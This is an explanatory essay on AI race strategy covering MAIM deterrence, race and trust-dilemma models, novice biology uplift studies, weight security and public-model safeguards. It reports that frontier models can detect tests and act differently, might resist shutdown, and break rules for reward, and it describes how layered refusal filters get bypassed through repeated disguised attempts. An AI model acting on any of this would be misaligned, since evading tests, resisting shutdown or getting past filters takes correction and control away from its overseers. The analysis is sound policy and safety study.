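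Even a finished bunker would not be safe. Hackers might get in, or an employee might sabotage the work, possibly under pressure from a foreign government. Rivals could also interfere during the long construction. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years. Long before the project was ready to run, a rival could also threaten something else the United States values instead of the data centre.

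The delay is a stronger argument against building a bunker than the cost. Private companies already spend sums of this size on infrastructure, so a government that believed its survival was at stake could probably afford one. It would have much more trouble making up for several extra years of construction, which would use up the whole lead that Aschenbrenner hoped for. The delay would matter less if the rival were also losing time, as it would be under the Harrises' plan to disrupt Chinese AI.

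Bunkers would not help against threats to other targets. But a rival that made such threats would be at the top of the escalation ladder, where it would itself have the most to lose.

Protection against spies raises a similar problem. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that keeping out a superpower's spies would take many years and would probably mean dismissing Chinese nationals, requiring security clearances and moving the remaining staff to a desert. He thought American AI would lose much of its workforce as a result. He considered it more urgent to protect companies against terrorists and disloyal insiders, which is also much more achievable. Harris and Harris saw the same difficulty but preferred faster vetting.

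### The outcome tree for a US project

The authors drew the possible results of a US project as a branching tree. It has six paths:

| Does China sabotage the project? | Who gets ahead? | What happens in the recursion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | | | Escalation |
| No | China | China loses control | Everyone dies |
| No | China | China keeps control and builds a superweapon | China crushes the United States |
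| No | United States | The United States loses control | Everyone dies |
| No | United States | The United States keeps control and builds a superweapon | The United States crushes China |
| No | United States | The United States keeps control but gets no superweapon | Escalation |

*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that the typical outcome is extreme escalation and the worst is human extinction. Only one of the six paths in its outcome tree ends in the dominance that a monopoly project is meant to achieve. But the tree gives no probabilities, so the number of paths leading to an outcome doesn't show how likely it is. Escalation is typical only if China would probably sabotage the project, which is the point in dispute.

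In the last path, China never attacks, and the United States pulls ahead and keeps control of its AI but does not reach superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation, so the United States would have taken on the dangers of a bid for dominance and gained almost nothing.

The tree also leaves out some plausible outcomes, such as Chinese sabotage failing or a small cyberattack leading the two governments to negotiate. The second is close to what MAIM is meant to achieve. In the tree, sabotage leads to escalation, while the ladder offers a way to keep sabotage limited. The two are consistent only if preparations made beforehand can stop a small attack from growing into a large one.

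### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM would arise without a treaty but could collapse into war if states did not maintain it. The paper therefore proposes several kinds of preparation.

One proposal from Hendrycks and Khoja is to settle, as far as possible, what would provoke an attack. Their red line is an intelligence recursion. They argue that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. The line is clear in principle but harder to apply, because a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages were arguably already visible in the role coding agents play in AI engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness and expect governments to clarify the line by talking to each other.

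Another measure is to build large data centres far from cities. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos in remote places so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. Hendrycks gave Frazier the example of a power plant that supplies both a data centre and a city. Disabling it would harm many people who have nothing to do with the project, and their government would be more likely to retaliate.

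The most unusual proposal is that governments should agree not to harden their data centres. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country that could shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. The authors consider hardening impractical, but they argue that even rumours of it could make a rival believe that a bid for dominance had begun, and push it to attack before it was too late.

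States would also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs chatbots. Otherwise a frightened government might attack every large facility it could find. The authors suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and they cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other members' territory. They also raise an idea they call speculative, in which AI inspectors would examine code inside a data centre and report only whether it complied with the rules. This would reveal far less than a human inspector might learn or leak. In the most cooperative form of the standoff, states would share off-switches for one another's projects.

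These treaties are encouraging evidence that rivals can agree to stay exposed to each other, but such agreements do not always last. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020.

The authors add that the standoff would work only among governments that respond rationally to threats, so states would also have to keep large numbers of AI chips away from rogue actors.

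MAIM is modelled on MAD, in which states deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, but under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM does not depend on the sabotaged state knowing who was responsible. They also think the threats would be useful if a state raced anyway, because it would have to spend money on protection and could see its rivals' alarm growing with each step. This claim is more modest than the seventh step of the original argument, in which a rational state does not try at all.

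### How the standoff would end

The authors don't expect or want a permanent stalemate. A state that wants the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspection, because rivals are less likely to be alarmed by a project they can check. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as "an organic pathway toward cooperation", with agreed verification replacing spying over some years.

The plan in the paper's conclusion still ends with superintelligence, but built jointly and much later. Under this plan, ordinary AI first makes countries richer and gives them more to lose from conflict. Once tensions ease, governments allow a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might accept a recursion under such conditions.

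Fear of sabotage could well persuade a government to admit inspectors. It is less clear why governments that had spent years threatening each other's data centres would later trust a joint project in which AI develops better AI, since they would still run some risk of losing control of it.

### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that states will sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and that they should preserve the mutual vulnerability that makes this sabotage possible. Readers often treat these descriptive and prescriptive claims as one.

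"Superintelligence Strategy" says that MAIM "is the default", but this is a forecast. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that Chinese officials already thought this way. According to TIME, he and his co-authors expected MAIM to become the default as governments recognized the possibility.

Delaney has put numbers on this claim by dividing it into three parts. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives another 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together:

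0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's judgments, but the calculation shows that sabotage ends the project only if the victim decides not to rebuild or retaliate, which is easy to overlook. Although each part looks more likely than not, Delaney puts the chance of the whole sequence at only about one in four. That is low for a default outcome, but high enough that a government planning a national project could not ignore it.

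The authors deny that they are advocating attacks, and compare their paper to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence, which did not call for nuclear war. But they also recommend developing better cyberattacks, and in TIME they urged the United States to make clear that any rival project aimed at superintelligence would "provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja went further, arguing that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. A government that followed this advice would make the predicted sabotage more likely.

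The TIME essay also described MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage", which is hard to reconcile with mutual vulnerability. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether the United States meant to let rivals disable its projects or only to disable theirs.

Someone who expects China to sabotage American AI might still reject the recommendation and conclude that the United States should harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one led by the United States. For example, someone who thinks safety is almost impossible without a long pause might accept a high risk of conflict to get one.

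Some American security specialists do not want to preserve the vulnerability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. If these warnings deterred attacks, they would protect ordinary AI services but also make it safer for the United States to attempt the kind of project that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

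## The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

Sabotage is only one way a national project could harm the country that starts it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy at home. The paper appeared a month after the Commission's proposal.

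Katzke and Futerman describe their argument as an internal critique, in which they accept their opponents' two assumptions to see what follows. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed about superintelligence, and concerned above all with their own survival. Someone who rejects either assumption has much less reason to race. A country could still pursue a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman regard as a different policy.

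### Three ways to avoid a war

As in the MAIM argument, China or Russia might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project could overcome their nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman think a rival could convince itself that a limited strike would stay limited, because the United States would not want a nuclear war either. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly fought the leader. This is weak evidence, since players in a war game don't risk the losses of a real war.

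In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions.

One possibility is that the United States' nuclear-armed rivals have not understood what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman answer that there would then be nothing to race against, because the whole case for a US project is that China is racing too. But a government might start early because it expects China to recognise the stakes later, and hope to finish before then. A better answer is that the project would itself alert China, since Beijing would be unlikely to overlook a programme that Congress had funded and compared to the atomic bomb.

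The second condition is that the United States hides its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely because China could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

The third is that China thinks its chance of winning is good enough that an attack isn't worth the risk. In that case the race would be dangerously close. Both countries would put almost everything into speed, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

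Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the project gains no lead. If they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack, so the government protection that advocates want could make war more likely.

The three conditions do not cover a rival that knows it is losing but does not dare attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman think the risk of an attack is large enough that both sides would be better off holding back, though they do not claim that an attack would be certain.

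### Losing control of the AI

If the project avoided war and succeeded, its operators would have to control a system that could, by assumption, defeat the armed forces of a superpower.

In reinforcement learning, a central training method, engineers reward behaviour that looks right instead of writing such a system's goals line by line, and the system changes in ways that earn more reward. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, so rewarding that behaviour does not determine which goals the system has. Differences between those goals may show only when people use the system for real work. Frontier models can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

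Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. A system with slightly wrong goals might therefore resist being switched off, even if it were not hostile to people. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain reward, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

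Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is higher if it brings a decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. The harm would be greater because a system that could overpower any army could also overpower the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. The most likely source of a sudden jump is an intelligence recursion, in which methods that controlled one generation of AI may fail on the next and researchers have little time to find new ones.

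The point about harm is hard to dispute, but the point about probability is weaker, because a shortage of time matters much less if control turns out to be easy. Aschenbrenner proposed to gain time through a long American lead. Katzke and Futerman in effect reply with their argument about war, that a long and visible American lead would most tempt China to attack.

### Concentrated power at home

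Aschenbrenner fears a permanent Chinese dictatorship, and Katzke and Futerman see a similar danger in the United States. A few people would control an American superintelligence, perhaps a company's executives, a project director or part of the security services. That would give them a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreign armies, and make a coup far more likely to succeed.

Aschenbrenner trusted American institutions, including officers who refuse illegal orders, to prevent this. That safeguard weakens once machines replace the officers, because a machine built to obey would not refuse. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Choosing those principles would require public debate, which a fast and secret project would prevent. They also raise the possibility that no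 design is compatible with democracy, in which case the best result might be "enlightened despotism".

This argument weakens the moral case for racing more than the strategic one. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, as long as the United States remained a democracy. They also model the state as a single rational actor, which leaves out the different interests of citizens and officials. Concentrated power is a danger to citizens but may appeal to the officials who would hold it and who would decide whether to race.

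### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Many people who accept these dangers still think that a race is unavoidable. Both countries would like to stop, they say, but each would gain by continuing while the other stopped. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side races only if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with these payoffs, here with the American payoff first:

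| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

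If a country racing alone got 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. The two countries would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where the only stable outcome is a race worth 1 to each, although both could have had 10.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side will cheat as soon as it thinks it can get away with it, so an agreement needs nearly perfect inspections or severe punishments to hold. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping its word, so inspections only have to reassure each side that the other is complying.

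The reassurance each side needs depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be "far from perfect". If the payoff for racing alone were 9, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each side would need to think the other more likely than not to hold back before doing so itself.

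Another of their examples requires even more confidence in China. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build its own. For Washington to hold back, an agreement would have to cut the chance of Chinese cheating to below 10%.

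Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, worked out when each game applies. In their model, the first country to build AGI receives A and the second receives B. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a country that races. If either races, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

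(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival. For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and a cautious country has a 20% chance of winning, the gain is 3. If the shared cost is below 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, mutual restraint becomes stable. So Abraham and colleagues do not claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma, despite their title. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

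### The Roussel model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model, published in May 2026, has two states and four main variables:

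- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a state that loses the race gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formula it works like luck, so a higher value makes the capability gap matter less.

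Each state either pauses or races. A pausing state has a safety level of 1, which means no risk of catastrophe. A racing state has a safety level of 0.85, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and the catastrophe hits both states. A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the state's own safety level and r is its rival's. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If one state races while its rival pauses, the racing state's capability is treated as 0.15 higher.

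Take two evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), and suppose that C is 3. Winning is then worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −3. A state that races while its rival pauses wins with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. The same method gives the other three payoffs:

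| One state's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by matching the other's choice to race or pause, so the two face a trust dilemma. A state will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will pause too.

Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *trust*. With evenly matched states and the same settings, it occurs when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which they call *preemption*. Above 8.9, it does better by pausing even if its rival races, which they call *harmony*. Pausing against a racing rival lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival might still lose. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that small reduction is worth giving up most of the chance of winning.

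The fourth outcome, *subversion*, requires a clear leader. If Δ is 0.2 and C is 2, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning when both states pause. Racing raises this to 38%, which the laggard considers worth the danger. The leader is still more likely than not to win and has more to lose from a catastrophe, so it pauses. American advocates of a race fear this situation, with a careful United States and a reckless China, but in the model the leader would do worse by racing too.

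### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The two boundaries move a long way when the assumptions change. For evenly matched states, the formula gives:

| Assumptions | Racing always pays if C is below | Pausing always pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk and speed boost both 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
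| Risk of 5%, speed boost still 15% | 6.8 | 32.1 |

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes restraint easier, as Roussel and colleagues note. The last two rows show a weakness in the model, which uses a single number, 15%, for both the danger of racing and the speed it gains, although there is no reason for the two to be equal. If racing brings the same speed gain but only a 5% risk, a catastrophe has to be more than four times as bad before mutual restraint becomes stable.

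The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers. The median estimate for human extinction is around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Roussel and colleagues chose a number within this range and acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. The respondents were judging advanced AI in general, not comparing a race with a pause.

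The model also simplifies by assuming that a pause removes all risk and that one state still wins superintelligence safely, which makes pausing look better than it would be. It doesn't separately count the harm of a preventive war, which makes racing look better. The model can show which beliefs would support a moratorium, but it can't establish that governments hold them. Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

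### Effects on safety research and on China

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that solving the technical problem of control would not make a race safe. They list five possible catastrophes:

1. AI systems with the wrong goals seize power.
2. The people who control an obedient AI misuse it.
3. A rival starts a preventive war.
4. Many smaller disruptions together cause societies to collapse.
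5. Competition leads people to hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer control their institutions.

Better control methods would directly prevent only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which usually take longer than technical research.

A race would also make safety research less useful. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a warning helps only if the developer is able to stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. This is a reply to the claim that safety researchers need the most advanced models as soon as possible. The reply is weaker if AI systems can do the safety research themselves, since they might achieve a great deal in a short time. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum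 expect a competitive project to use most of that AI labour to increase capabilities instead.

The arguments against racing would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Initially, a lone racer gets a payoff of 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each side 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. The danger of catastrophe lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1, and doubts about whether the winner would dominate lower the lone racer's payoff to 3. The benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5.

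The first change leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact because it includes the danger only when both sides race. A lone racer could also lose control, so the change understates the case against racing. The last change produces a trust dilemma, but it assumes that cooperation would work well, which advocates of racing deny.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2025 they did not think one had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers were moving between countries, and companies were publishing the weights of many advanced models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was racing to superintelligence. They noted that the US government was not consistently racing either, since it had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In a trust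 dilemma, a US national project could lead China to abandon restraint and start racing.

Rendall and colleagues add the simpler risk that the United States might start a race and lose it. They also point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each enter a war expecting to win.

One proposal from Rendall and colleagues would not require an agreement. They think a country that learns how to control advanced AI should share its methods with rivals, because no state benefits when a rival loses control. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make AI follow instructions also make it more useful to a rival, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

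### Leaders who see less danger

The most serious objection to this argument is that the people in charge may not believe the risk is anywhere near 15%. Rendall et al. expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. both list differing beliefs among their models' omissions.

Hunter Ash, a commentator who opposes efforts to slow AI, argued in 2026 that deterrence could not work for AGI as it does for nuclear weapons, because a country can build a bomb without using it, while building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

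A philosophy teacher's reply, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), includes a simple formula for the level of risk above which mutual restraint is stable:

risk = 1 / (1 + D/W)

In this formula, D is how bad a catastrophe would be and W is how good winning would be. The threshold is 50% only if the two are equal. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, it falls to 10%. But a country that puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at exactly 10% would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before it paused. With the same payoffs, a country that puts the chance at 20% would need to be about 44% confident.

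The formula also shows why disagreement about the risk is so damaging. One sceptical government is enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, but Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, seeing this, will do better by racing too.

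Roussel and colleagues reply that beliefs are changing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In an October 2025 poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

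This evidence is stronger for researchers and the public than for the leaders who would decide. Roussel and colleagues also count as evidence President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The philosophy teacher notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned the danger of losing control. But Amodei and Musk have continued to build frontier models. They may be doing so because they expect others to continue regardless, as people do in a trust dilemma when they don't trust each other.

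Katzke and Futerman's internal critique is another reply. A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to fund a crash programme for it, and one who thinks it could defeat a nuclear power should worry about what it would do out of control. A leader could coherently believe that superintelligence would be both immensely powerful and easy to control, and that belief would favour racing. But even this leader would risk war, because Beijing would fear an American superintelligence that reliably followed Washington's orders.

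## Keeping weaponisable AI from rogue actors

Threats of retaliation work on governments because governments have cities, data centres and a future to lose. A terrorist group may have no territory to threaten, and its members may be willing to die. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes using nonproliferation to limit what rogue actors are able to do, rather than relying on deterrence, which is meant to change what states intend to do. AI could also make retaliation harder, since victims may struggle to trace an AI-assisted cyberattack to its source.

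The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Japan later executed the cult's leader, but the prospect of punishment had not stopped him. The cult also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and some trained scientists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that AI could give a similar group the expertise it lacks.

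They also argue that AI often helps attackers more than defenders. A virus can usually spread far faster than researchers can develop a vaccine. Operators of power grids and waterworks can leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because the equipment must keep running or its maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient.

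### The comparison with uranium

Governments already keep the ingredients of other weapons away from terrorists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates export controls on uranium and plutonium, and the Australia Group does the same for chemical precursors and dangerous pathogens. Even rivals have cooperated on this. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid to secure nuclear and chemical material left unguarded after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to see a similar interest in restricting weaponisable AI, since no government gains if terrorists can engineer a virus.

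The nonproliferation proposal would control AI at three points: the chips, the model weights, and the models that companies offer to the public. Chips are the closest match to uranium because they are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count.

Enriched uranium is a poor comparison for model weights because weights can be copied. Stealing a kilogram of uranium leaves a gap in the inventory and gives the thief only that kilogram, while a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and can make a million more copies at almost no cost. Security that stops 99 out of 100 uranium thefts is mostly successful, but one leak of model weights could be enough to supply everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a better comparison, to a bioweapons "cookbook", which nobody can take back once it is public.

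AI also has far more everyday uses than enriched uranium. Hundreds of millions of people use the same models that a terrorist might want, so controls that would be reasonable for a nuclear fuel plant could do a lot of harm to everyone else if applied to AI.

### How much AI helps novices

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) says that between June and August that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed models whose biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. But a high test score does not show that a model can help an untrained person do something dangerous. Two studies published in February 2026 measured this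 more directly and got very different results.

The first took place entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten of them, who had no science or engineering background, alternated between working with AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

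Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the comparison may favour the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the participants had not learned to use them effectively. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information that could have harmful uses.

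Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

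| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core sequence, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result. It did seem to help with parts of the work, as people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

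So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore compatible with no help or a substantial benefit, but it makes a fivefold increase in success unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

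Both studies used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, so they may understate the current risk. But the laboratory trial may overstate the risk in one respect, because it supplied the equipment and materials, and a real group would face obstacles that the participants did not.

Neither study tested people who already had some training. Hong and colleagues note that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. A group with one competent biologist might therefore gain more from AI than a group of novices. If so, the laboratory result is less reassuring, although such a group would also be more capable without AI.

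Controlled evidence on cyberattacks is thinner. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, found in a small case study that AI agents made it easier for a novice to start taking part in hacking competitions, mainly by providing structure and guidance. This was an educational exercise, and competitions are easier than attacks on defended networks. But hacking needs no laboratory skills, so results from a computer-based test should carry over to real attacks better than they do in biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Claude Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

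### Protecting model weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards and train it further for harmful work. Insiders are a particular danger because they may already have access. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a researcher who makes a return visit to an adversarial country, where officials press for confidential research ideas before letting the researcher leave. Other insiders might leak weights because they believe that technology should be free to all or that AI systems deserve freedom.

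The paper's main defence against insiders is least privilege, meaning only employees who need the weights for their work can access them. It also recommends several layers of protection, so that one stolen password or careless employee does not expose everything. Some of the measures are simple, such as closing the blinds during internal presentations and locking unattended screens.

A stranger suggestion is for companies to announce that they have hidden back doors in their models' weights, whether or not they have. A foreign army might then hesitate to run important systems on a stolen model. But the announcement would do little to deter a terrorist who only wanted to ask the model questions on an isolated computer.

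Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to help with vetting, partly by loosening anti-discrimination rules that limit background checks. Security agencies would also tell companies how foreign hackers operate, and companies would share information about dismissed employees they considered high security risks. That last measure needs an appeals process, because a company could otherwise use it against staff who complained about bad security. The Harrises' account of OpenAI suggests that such complaints can be justified and unwelcome.

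These measures are meant to stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that keeping out a superpower's spies would take years and drive away much of the workforce. According to the paper, such secrecy would also increase the risk of sabotage, because a rival that could no longer see into a laboratory might assume the worst. The paper argues that publicly releasing a dangerous model could be much worse than having a rival state steal it, since terrorists are far more likely than governments to use biological weapons.

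This order of priorities is sensible, but the two dangers are connected. Each state that steals a model becomes another possible source of leaks, because it has its own disloyal employees and may guard the weights badly.

### Safeguards on models offered to the public

Securing a model's weights is little use if the company's chatbot will explain how to make a weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and use filters to scan the user's messages and the model's answers. They can also add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that some systems with combined defences withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded.

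Each layer is meant to catch some of what the others miss. If three layers each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three. But a disguise that gets past one filter often gets past another, and an attacker can keep trying. Even at one in a thousand, about ten of 10,000 attempts would succeed.

A company that checks its customers' identities can ban someone who keeps testing the safeguards. Hendrycks and his co-authors would apply strict safeguards to new anonymous accounts and relax them for verified users, such as virologists. Laboratories that order hazardous biological material already have to justify the purchase. The checks would inconvenience honest users, and a group with enough patience could recruit someone with real credentials, but that would be harder than opening another account.

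Under the proposal, the government would also test safeguards, since officials hold classified knowledge about weapons that companies lack. Developers would not need a licence, because good practice changes every year and most agencies do not have the expertise to keep up. Instead, if someone used a model to cause great harm, the law would presume that its developer was partly liable, which would give every developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards.

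Liability works best for damage that a company can afford to pay for. No AI company could pay for a pandemic, and once damages exceed what a company can pay, the prospect of even greater damages adds nothing to its incentive to prevent harm. A court would also have to establish which model the attacker had used. Advance testing works regardless of whether the company can pay or the model can be identified, so it complements liability well.

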